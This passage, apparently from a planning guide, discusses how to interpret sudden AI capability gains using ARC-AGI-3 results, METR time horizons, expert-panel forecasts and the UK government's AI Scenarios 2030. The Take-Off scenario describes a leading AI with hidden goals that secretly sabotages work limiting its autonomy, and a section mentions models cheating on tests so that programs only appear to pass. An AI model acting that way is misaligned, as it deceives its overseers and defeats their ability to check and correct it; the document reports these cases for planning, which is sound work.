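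### Faults in the comparable series

The Standard scores are the ones to compare over time, but the test conditions changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that it changed the prompt in June. GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only an action, which left them no notes to carry into the next turn. The new prompt explicitly told models that their notes would carry over. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated that this would cost $40,000. The change may have raised later GPT and Gemini scores, but it probably matters less for the March record, which a Claude model held.

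The step from July to September is less certain than the whole rise since March. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) says ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at "high" reasoning effort. Astra scored 54.8 per cent at its own "high" setting, which makes the gain 25 points instead of 33, although the two companies' settings may not match. Astra's runs may also have had a larger budget. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all of Astra's Standard runs cost more than $26,000.

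ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages. Astra scored 17.5 per cent at "low" effort and 35.2 per cent at "none", the reverse of what one would expect. If results can vary that much for no clear reason, a gap of 25 points between two models is only moderately good evidence of a real difference. An increase from 0.5 to more than 50 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list doesn't specify a harness for these scores, and it gives GPT-6 99.95 per cent, not 62.7, so the new scores can't safely be compared with Opus 5's 30.16. They still suggest that Astra's gain was not a fluke, because models from two other companies reached nearly the same level within about ten weeks. With scores this close to 100 per cent, ARC-AGI-3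 can't measure the next jump.

### Why a combined index can stay on trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines results from many tests on one scale. It estimates each model's general ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. When Astra came out, the index was still close to its trend of 14 to 16 points a year.

This is compatible with a large jump on one test. If an index were a plain average of 40 tests and one of them rose from 8 to 63 per cent, the index would rise by only 1.4 points. Epoch's calculation is more complicated than an average, but it estimates the level of ability that best explains all of a model's results, so one unusual score has limited influence there too. A score close to 100 per cent adds little, because it shows only that the model is too good for the test.

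The index is useful for judging how broad a jump is. Its trend is roughly a straight line, so planners can convert a gap into time by dividing it by the trend's yearly rise. At 15 points a year, a gain worth eight months of progress across all tests would put a model 10 points above the trend. Astra was much closer to the trend than that, which is fairly good evidence against a jump in everything at once. A firm that uses models for ordinary office work could reasonably have left its plan unchanged, but a website that relies on unfamiliar puzzles to keep out automated visitors needed to revise its plan.

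Other tests did show a jump. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). Its median forecast was that they could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the suite. It is also not fully independent of ARC-AGI-3, since some of the biggest gains were on older puzzles in the ARC series. AISI's hardened cyber range, which GPT-6 Astra got through and Sol did not, is more useful as a second measure because it does not involve puzzles.

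### When users get the better harness too

An organisation that wants to know what it faces should count gains that come from changing the harness, even though researchers studying whether models are improving faster should keep the harness constant and ignore those gains. The two settings OpenAI switched on were already standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so the official score of 7.8 per cent understated what customers could do with Sol in July. Someone who followed only the leaderboard would have dated part of the September jump too late.

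A harness can also spread faster than a model. Developers can add a memory feature to a product overnight for all its existing users, so the diffusion lag may be close to zero. A new harness can also make the work cheaper. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used about half as many tokens and was 3.66 times as fast. A plan that assumes AI labour will stay expensive could fail because of the lower cost alone.

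Planners can disregard a gain if the harness works only on the test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its games and tried them on others. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, says that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. The team sees this as proof of how much ability goes unused, but it is promoting its own product, so a planner should wait for someone else to repeat the result on unpublished games.

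Whether to count cheating as failure also depends on who is using the result. METR's standard rule, which does so, suits an employer, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is a failure. But a security team needs to know whether a model can find and exploit hidden weaknesses, since that ability is itself a threat, and counting all cheating as failure hides it. Even then, the 270-hour figure is far outside the range METR trusts, so the team would learn more from a cyber test.

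### A check for planners

A planner who sees a surprising result can ask five things about it:

1. Did the old and new models do the same tasks? If the tester changed the tasks, did it run some older models on the new ones?
2. Was the harness the same, including the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort and the spending limit?
3. Was the scoring the same, and does the gain survive under another sensible scoring rule?
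4. Does a second measure, with different tasks and preferably a different tester, show the gain too?
5. Is there evidence from use that people can get more done with the new model?

Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 passes the first and fourth tests and, with the reservations above, the second and third. Sol's longer horizons fail the third because they disappear under METR's standard rule. The fourth test matters most when a tester can't keep conditions constant, and Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that several imperfect signals are more useful than any single metric. They note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, so planners should choose a replacement before they need one.

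Evidence from use is usually the hardest to get. OpenAI investigated Sol's low score partly because the model had already finished *Pokémon FireRed* and, by the company's account, solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Such examples can show that a test score is misleading, but people choose the impressive ones, so they are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. An organisation can get better evidence by keeping a fixed set of its own tasks and running each new model on them. If the old model completes 16 of 40 tasks and the new one 28, the gain is 30 percentage points with a margin of error of about 21 points, so a set of this size can detect a large jump but not a small one.

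These tasks also show whether a longer horizon helps with the organisation's own work. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. A firm whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always failed would gain little from its two-hour horizon.

If a gain passes the first four checks, the planner can treat it as a gain in ability and estimate its size. If it comes from a harness that users already have, the planner should still include it, using the date they got the harness. If the tester can't say how large the gain is, as with Sol, the planner has to test the plan against a range, which under METR's standard rule means trying it at both 5 hours and 40 hours. A plan that works at both doesn't depend on the exact figure, but one that fails at 40 hours needs revising before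 METR finishes writing longer tasks.

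## An expert panel's forecast of AI task length

An organisation that has no forecast to compare its test results with can use an expert panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR published a result close to the panel's median answer before the survey closed.

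### Who the forecasters are

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public. Panel members receive a survey roughly once a month. Experts earn $2,000 a year for taking part, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

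Experts who agree to join may differ from those who decline. The institute listed about 4,000 people, of whom roughly 280 took part, and others joined by referral. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of respondents. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18 per cent of those invited and only 8 per cent of respondents. The institute gives over-represented groups less weight and each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight. The weighting barely changed the results, but it can't correct for traits the institute doesn't measure, such as being too busy with model development to respond. The professions gave similar forecasts, so asking only people in the industry would not give a planner a forecast of much faster progress.

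For a quantity such as a time horizon, panelists usually give three numbers, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone who answers 2.4, 3.4 and 4.8 hours thinks the result has a one in four chance of being below 2.4, an even chance of being above 3.4, and a one in four chance of being above 4.8. Panelists get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, because the penalty for a result above their 75th percentile is three times as large as for a result the same distance below it, and the ratio is reversed for the 25th. The institute's headline figure is the median of the 50th percentile answers.

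### The forecast for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, on the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tests by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with almost eight months of the year left, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. Anthropic had announced the model 13 days before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting how an existing model would score.

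The doubling time a forecast implies is the number of months it covers divided by the number of doublings. This forecast covers 8.4 months, from 20 April to 31 December, and going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5), or 1.18 doublings. The expert median therefore implies a doubling time of 7.1 months. That is close to the pace from 2019 to 2025, when horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year. AISI's estimate from METR's 80 per cent results was much shorter, at 4.2 months. The table applies both doubling times to both starting points.

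| Starting point | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 7.1 months | 3.4 hours |
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 4.2 months | 6.0 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 7.1 months | 6.6 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 4.2 months | 11.2 hours |

Projecting from the May result almost doubles the experts' forecast, even at the slow pace they implied. Their forecast implied that the record would reach 3.1 hours in early December, so Mythos Preview was nearly seven months ahead of it. It was just under four months ahead of the 4.2-month trend.

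All four rows assume steady exponential growth, although records rise in steps as new models appear. The first two rows also assume 1.5 hours was the trend value on 20 April. That record came from an earlier model, so the trend was probably somewhat higher by then. The last two rows assume Mythos Preview's lead persists. Counting from 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model, raises the last figure from 11 hours to about 13.

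The shorter doubling time may overstate later progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. At a 4.2-month doubling time, the best 80 per cent horizon would have been only 30 minutes about seven months before the survey. Much of the data behind that trend may therefore come from horizons below 30 minutes, where progress was easier, which is a reason to treat 11 hours as a severe case rather than the central one.

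The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80 per cent horizon of 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the record were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours at the end of 2030, the doubling time would have lengthened from seven months to more than three years. Some experts may expect such a slowdown. But the two medians can come from different people, and people may think differently when asked for a date than when asked for a number of hours. A planner who used the 2026 forecast for next year's budget and the 2030 forecast for a five-year strategy would be relying on two incompatible rates of progress, and could discover this by comparing the forecasts, without any new test result.

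### What testers found afterwards

METR's next notable result, for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, showed no further rise under its standard scoring rule. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on newer models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. That counts against a stall after Mythos Preview, but even if exponential growth continues, the year-end figure could still be near 6 hours or near 11.

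METR also found that models were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A firm that employs people mainly to decide what is worth doing should therefore put less weight on a longer horizon than a firm with a large backlog of well-specified programming jobs.

The longer tasks also make the forecast harder to judge, because the panel made it when METR was using the old suite. The institute had planned for this kind of change in an earlier question about a mathematics benchmark. If the benchmark's owner changed the problems, the institute would commission a test on the original set or, if that was impossible, ask independent experts to decide. An organisation that ties a decision to a published score needs a similar rule.

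Other evidence from November is mixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and other companies may not have sped up as much. Forecasters who rely on the long-run trend would miss such an acceleration.

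The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both METR's chart and the OpenAI data could be right, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, which office work often lacks. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours could therefore be too low for METR's chart but too high for a firm planning how much of its own work to hand over to AI.

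### Uncertainty and disagreement

A median of 3.4 hours gives no indication of how many panelists thought 11 hours possible. To find out, the institute pools whole distributions. It fits a curve to each panelist's three answers and averages the curves:

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x) is the chance panelist *i* gives to a result of *x* or less, wᵢ is that panelist's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this weighted average a linear pool.

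Suppose six of ten equally weighted forecasters expect about 3 hours and the other four expect about 8. Each forecast has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The first six give a 2 per cent chance of more than 6 hours, and the other four give 80 per cent. The median answer is 3 hours, but the pooled chance of more than 6 hours is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 80, or about 33 per cent. A planner who saw only the median might not prepare for a task length above 6 hours, even though it has a one in three chance.

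The spread of the pool has two sources:

variance of the pool = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first term is the average of the forecasters' own variances, so it measures how unsure they are individually. The second measures disagreement, or how far their averages μᵢ lie from the pool's average μ. In the example, measured in doublings, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.48, so disagreement accounts for about two-thirds of the variance.

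When six people give a 2 per cent chance of more than 6 hours and four give 80 per cent, at least one group is badly wrong, and a planner should ask both groups for their reasons to try to find out which. If all ten had given a one in three chance, the pooled figure would be the same, but asking them more questions would probably not help much.

Across all the LEAP questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 per cent of the variance to individual uncertainty and 51 per cent to disagreement between panelists. One question asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18 per cent, but the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3 to 34.6 per cent. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting at least two points on a distribution instead of a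 single median, and showing the range of disagreement separately where there is room.

The pooled forecast is least reliable in its tails, which matter most in a stress test. LEAP panelists don't give a 90th or 99th percentile, so everything above the 75th depends on the curve the institute chooses. For a quantity with no upper limit, it uses a gamma distribution. Fitted to the answers 2.4, 3.4 and 4.8 hours, that curve gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of more than 11 hours. A log-normal curve, another common choice, fits the same answers about equally well but gives about 1 per cent. An organisation concerned about task lengths above 11 hours should ask forecasters directly how likely they are.

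Murphy and colleagues also note that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is not well calibrated. It is usually too wide, which would make a stress test slightly too harsh. This is a small concern if the forecasters all err in the same direction, because averaging can't remove a shared error.

### The record of forecasters

The Federal Reserve could judge the severity of its 2009 stress scenario from 30 years of forecast errors. LEAP is too new for that, but its early record suggests that its experts tend to underestimate AI progress. The panel's forecasts include scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

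There was a similar miss in an earlier contest, the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Someone who gives many events a 2 per cent chance should expect a few of them to happen, so one surprise proves little. But it does suggest that a good record in forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to AI.

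Forecasters have sometimes done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast in a separate survey was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. This biggest miss was in the field where AISI later found a jump, which may not be a coincidence, but a single benchmark can't establish that.

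Forecasts have not always moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that expected waits on Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, have shrunk from 50 years to about five, but at least one of its dates has recently moved later. In 2023 the median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a fixed list of tests, was around 2026 or 2027. By late July 2026 it was August 2028. The July median for the "first general AI system", which has to meet harder conditions, was October 2032. The expected wait for weakly general AI still fell, from three or four years to two, but the 2023 forecast now looks too early. A planner who moved every forecast earlier to correct for past underestimates of progress would have made that one worse.

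### Testing a plan that uses the forecast

A planner with a surprising result should first find where it falls in the pooled distribution, taking account of the forecast's date. By 8 May, METR had measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, almost twice the figure of about 1.6 hours on the experts' implied path for that date. Comparing the result with the expert median of 3.4 hours is misleading because that forecast was for 31 December.

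The new record also rules out part of the year-end distribution, because a record can't fall unless the tester revises it. For the forecaster who answered 2.4, 3.4 and 4.8 hours, a log-normal curve puts about 43 per cent of the probability below the new record of 3.1 hours. Removing that part and rescaling the rest raises the median from 3.4 to about 4.5 hours. This is a minimum correction, because it leaves out what the result implies about the remaining months. The table's figures of 6.6 and 11.2 hours take that into account.

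The planner then needs to ask the forecasters what would follow if the shock happened. One question might be, "If METR reports an 80 per cent horizon of at least 11 hours by 31 December, what is the chance that our main competitor halves its prices within a year?" Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers have made little use of plain forecasts, which don't show how their choices would change the outcome. The planner can therefore add a second condition, such as the firm having already retrained its staff.

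The condition has to be something that would surprise the forecasters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters reconsidered their forecasts given hypothetical test results. They considered success on month-long, open-ended research projects informative, but thought that beating people on a set of day-long research tasks would add little information, because many already expected AI to do so by 2027.

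A panel's conditional answers also have to be consistent with its original forecast. Suppose a panel gives a 20 per cent chance that the competitor halves its prices, a 10 per cent chance of the shock, and a 60 per cent chance of the price cut if the shock occurs. The chance of the price cut without the shock must then be (20 − 0.1 × 60) ÷ 0.9, or about 16 per cent. If the panel says 25 per cent, at least one of its answers is wrong. Even consistent answers may not match how panellists will react to the shock. Over the nine months to spring 2026, 74 per cent of the LEAP participants who answered twice stayed within one point of their original forecast on a ten-point scale of AI's impact. A planner can keep the conditional answers and, if the shock happens, check whether the panel changes its forecast as much as it said it would.

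The planner should next read the explanations of the forecasters furthest from the median, looking for a mechanism or piece of data that the majority missed and for assumptions that can be checked. LEAP collects a written explanation with each forecast, averaging 92 words for experts. Reading these could have helped with the Cybench forecasts, where Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the low median. Some respondents had pointed to how hard they expected the test to be and had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test. A reader of those explanations could have corrected the first error in a few minutes by charting the trend.

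The reasons behind the low forecasts deserve the same attention. A forecaster could have given 2 hours because METR might publish no more results, or because they expected training methods to stop working. Only the second is a reason to delay preparations.

Finally, the planner checks which decisions change. A software firm might plan to let AI agents fix routine bugs overnight at an 80 per cent horizon of 2 hours, stop renewing a contract with outside testers at 5 hours, and hire fewer junior programmers at 10 hours. A forecast of 3.4 hours would change only the first decision. At 6 hours the firm would also stop renewing the contract, and at 11 hours all three decisions would change. The contract decision is urgent because starting from the May result takes the forecast past 5 hours even at the slower pace. The firm could sign for one year instead of two. The hiring decision depends on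 the most severe figure, and Naam's evidence is a good reason to try the models on the firm's own work before acting on that figure.

Better forecasts of capability won't settle every such decision. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Two people can agree on a forecast of 11 hours and still disagree about whether the firm will need fewer programmers, so the planner has to ask about that separately.

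### Tying scenarios to clusters of questions

Asking a panel again after each surprise takes time, so it helps to write the questions in advance. In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasting. Planners write several scenarios. For each one, they choose questions that will soon have clear answers and that together indicate whether events are moving towards that scenario. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions and update them as news arrives.

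The table shows an invented cluster of questions for a scenario in which AI takes over most routine software work by 2028. They all resolve by 30 June 2027.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if the scenario is coming | Chance of "yes" if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Does METR report an 80% horizon of at least 16 hours? | 80% | 20% |
| Does an open-weight model match the best closed model of six months earlier? | 60% | 30% |
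| Can the best model complete three-quarters of the firm's own test tasks? | 70% | 35% |

If the firm initially gives the scenario a 15 per cent chance, a "yes" to the first question raises that to 41 per cent, and a "yes" to all three raises it to 74 per cent. If the first answer is "yes" but the other two are "no", the chance is only about 16 per cent. Asking all three questions therefore keeps the firm from reacting to one spectacular benchmark result when nothing closer to its business has changed.

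Choosing informative questions is difficult. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method that asked experts for linked questions about AI risk whose answers would measurably change a later forecast. A firm can apply the same standard by dropping any question whose answer would barely change its estimate.

The 74 per cent figure is too high because the arithmetic above treats the three answers as independent within each scenario, when one better model could turn two of them to "yes". The percentages in the last two columns are also harder to check than ordinary forecasts. Readers can check whether METR reports 16 hours, but not how often it would have done so in the future that didn't happen.

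Clusters also depend on testers, so if METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, the first question may go unanswered just when progress is fastest. And a cluster can only give warning of a scenario someone has already written, so it would not have helped a firm that had never considered a jump in hacking ability. Some planners prepare for a range of crises without using probabilities, but they still have to think of the crises. A firm can guard against this by asking its forecasters in every survey what could happen in the next six months that none of the scenarios covers.

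## The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British policymakers, describes five versions of the world in 2030 in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It wrote the scenarios with AISI and DSIT so that departments could test policies against them, and anyone can use them to avoid the work of writing their own. The five cover a wide range of outcomes, but none contains a sudden jump in capability that a planner could use without adapting it.

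### From six uncertainties to five worlds

The method starts from critical uncertainties. For its first set, GO-Science listed 27 smaller questions about AI and grouped them into five. The new set has six:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, in which fields it matches people, and whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms hold it back.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries build the best models, who can afford them, and how open-weight models compare with closed ones.
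- **Security:** whether AI stays under human control, and how well malicious people exploit it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do on its own.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI replaces workers or helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** how far countries work together on AI, and whether competition over it makes conflict worse.

GO-Science then turns each uncertainty into an axis between two plausible extremes for 2030, scored from 1 to 5. The scores are relative, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and some malicious use remains even at a security score of 5.

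The next step is to combine the axes and check the combinations for coherence. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the first set, had five axes with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. GO-Science compared each extreme with every extreme on the other axes and eliminated combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. This is quick because ruling out one pair of extremes removes eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

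This technique is called morphological analysis. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used it for its own five AI scenarios, listing values for each factor and removing inconsistent combinations. GO-Science adapted four of the five scenarios in its 2026 set from earlier ones, although it rewrote all the text and had experts review it.

The table shows the scores that GO-Science gives each world.

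| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data on specialised work are scarce and current model designs reach their limits. AI still writes nearly all code and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, but it is poor at open-ended work and original ideas. A market correction in 2028 puts many start-ups out of business and slows British growth without causing a recession. Developers shift to turning existing models into cheaper products and spend less on safety research. Most organisations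 limit what AI can do unsupervised, so job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Attackers use AI, but defenders generally keep up.

**Open Frontier** has the same slowdown, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Businesses get cheap AI from many countries. Criminals automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and defenders fall behind.

In the **Augmented Growth** scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030. Laws, social expectations and limited computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so overall unemployment stays stable and wages rise. Allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents.

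In **Transformation Economy**, AI is equally capable, but two American companies supply the leading systems and firms mainly use them to replace staff. Only half the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

In **Take-Off**, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets versions about six months behind. China is close behind, so both sides neglect safety. The leading system has developed hidden goals during training. It controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. Economic growth reaches post-war boom levels, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

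GO-Science leaves British government action out of the scenarios so that departments can add their own policies and see the effects. It also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is, so a department that wants to know whether Take-Off has a one in five or a one in a hundred chance of happening has to get that estimate from forecasters.

### What changed between the two sets

GO-Science wrote the first set of scenarios in 2023 but published it only in April 2025. The slow scenario has changed the most. In the old one, "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 struggles with complex, multi-step reasoning and usually needs close supervision. In the new one, "Slow Burn", it completes software and security tasks that would take an expert days. Both have a capability score of 1, so the scores alone don't show that AI is much more capable in the new slow scenario.

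Test results were one reason for the update. GO-Science cites METR's finding that the 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and says such advances have materially shifted assessments of risk. It also cites rising investment, wider use and a new geopolitical situation. The list of uncertainties hardly changed, and GO-Science attributes the changes to peer review. For example, it separated labour displacement from adoption because how widely firms use AI is a different question from what happens to jobs.

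But the new set's evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, which is too slow to match the tests the set cites. At that rate, 4 minutes would have grown to only 39 minutes by February 2026. Growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months implies a doubling time of about three months. Two results give only a rough trend, and AISI's estimate of 4.2 months, based on METR's 80 per cent results, is probably more reliable, but it is still much shorter than seven months. AISI, which helped to write the scenarios, had published that estimate a month before they came out.

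In the two middle scenarios, AI can by 2030 complete tasks that take a person a month or longer. A software time horizon that started at 12 hours in February 2026 would reach a working month of 160 hours in April 2028 if it doubled every seven months, and in June 2027 if it doubled every 4.2 months. A department that depends on software or cybersecurity therefore has reason to use earlier dates for those fields than for, say, negotiation or policy advice. These dates don't justify moving the whole scenario two or three years earlier, because GO-Science warns that METR's figures don't measure messier work.

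### Where a sudden jump would fit

Take-Off comes closest to describing a jump, because it gives 2029 as the year when AI overtakes experts. But GO-Science doesn't say how capable models were the year before, or whether the change took three weeks or eighteen months. Without these details, a planner can't work out the size or speed of the jump. Transformation Economy also has a threshold in 2029 and leaves out the same details. The most clearly dated sudden event in Slow Burn is the market correction.

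The first set included a scenario closer to a shock, "Unpredictable Advanced AI". In it, years of steady progress end in the late 2020s, when open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents. The big companies take a few weeks to catch up, during which a small number of fast-moving people carry out attacks, cause accidents and make scientific breakthroughs. GO-Science scored the scenario 5 for capability and only 2 for use. In 2026 it merged the scenario into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped.

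The merger removed a useful combination, high capability with low adoption. In the new set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumes better AI leads to wider use, and that this might not hold. It is least likely to hold just after a jump, when a model has become much more capable but most organisations haven't yet changed how they work. The set therefore leaves out the conditions that an organisation caught by surprise would face in its first few months.

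Checking for coherence can cause the same problem in any set of scenarios built by morphological analysis. Very capable AI that hardly anyone uses may be implausible as a settled state in 2030, but it could easily last for six months in 2028. Planners who want to study shocks should check which of the rejected combinations could exist temporarily.

GO-Science suggests testing plans against shocks as a separate exercise. It distinguishes policies that fail unexpectedly, trends that stop and events nobody expected. Users ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their field and what preparations would help. A jump in capability fits this exercise well, but the printed examples concern failed safety checks, a company whose rivals can't catch up and worldwide support for safety standards. The user has to write the jump. (A single detailed narrative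 such as AI 2027 supplies more of the dates, and a later planning matrix codes crisis scenarios against these five worlds.)

Slow Burn is a good scenario for testing a sudden jump. Suppose that by early 2029 AI can do software tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and that this time horizon now doubles only every 18 months. In March a developer announces a model with a horizon of 160 hours. The model is two doublings, or 36 months, ahead of trend. If the horizon were doubling every four months, the same jump would put it only eight months ahead. Organisations that have adjusted to slow progress therefore lose more of the time they expected to have.

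Each of the other uncertainties then changes at its own rate. The scores below are invented, but a department could agree on its own scores in an afternoon.

| Uncertainty | Before the jump | One month after | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 3 | 2 |

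Access falls at first because only one company has the model, then recovers as open-weight models follow. Security worsens in the meantime, before most organisations have benefited from the new model.

An invented agency, for example, decides 10,000 benefit appeals a month and has enough staff to decide 12,000. Five months after the jump, cheap AI tools let almost anyone draft a long and competent appeal, and the number rises to 18,000 a month. The agency needs nine months from the announcement to hire and train more staff, so for four months it falls behind by 6,000 cases a month and builds a backlog of 24,000. If its pass mark is a backlog of no more than 12,000, it fails. To pass, it would need the new staff in place within seven months. If the same rise had come evenly over two years, and the agency had started hiring at the beginning, the backlog would have been about 1,500 when the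 new staff arrived.

The agency could pass in Slow Burn, where appeals barely increase, and in Augmented Growth, where it has years to adapt, yet fail if Slow Burn suddenly turned into something like Augmented Growth. Starting from Slow Burn also tests whether the agency can respond after it has stopped preparing. By 2029 it may have disbanded its AI team, and some of the start-ups that could have helped it will have gone bankrupt. GO-Science warns that slower progress could leave institutions more surprised by a later breakthrough, but it discusses this as a possibility for the 2030s.

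Britain's health department assumed that AI would be advanced and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It then checked its versions of them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This keeps the test from being too mild, but it doesn't test what happens to a health service that wrongly planned for slow progress, as some hospitals probably will have done.

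### Whether scenario sets improve decisions

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This shows that officials find them useful, but not that they made better decisions as a result. Few experiments have tested whether scenarios improve decisions, and none of those described below concerns AI.

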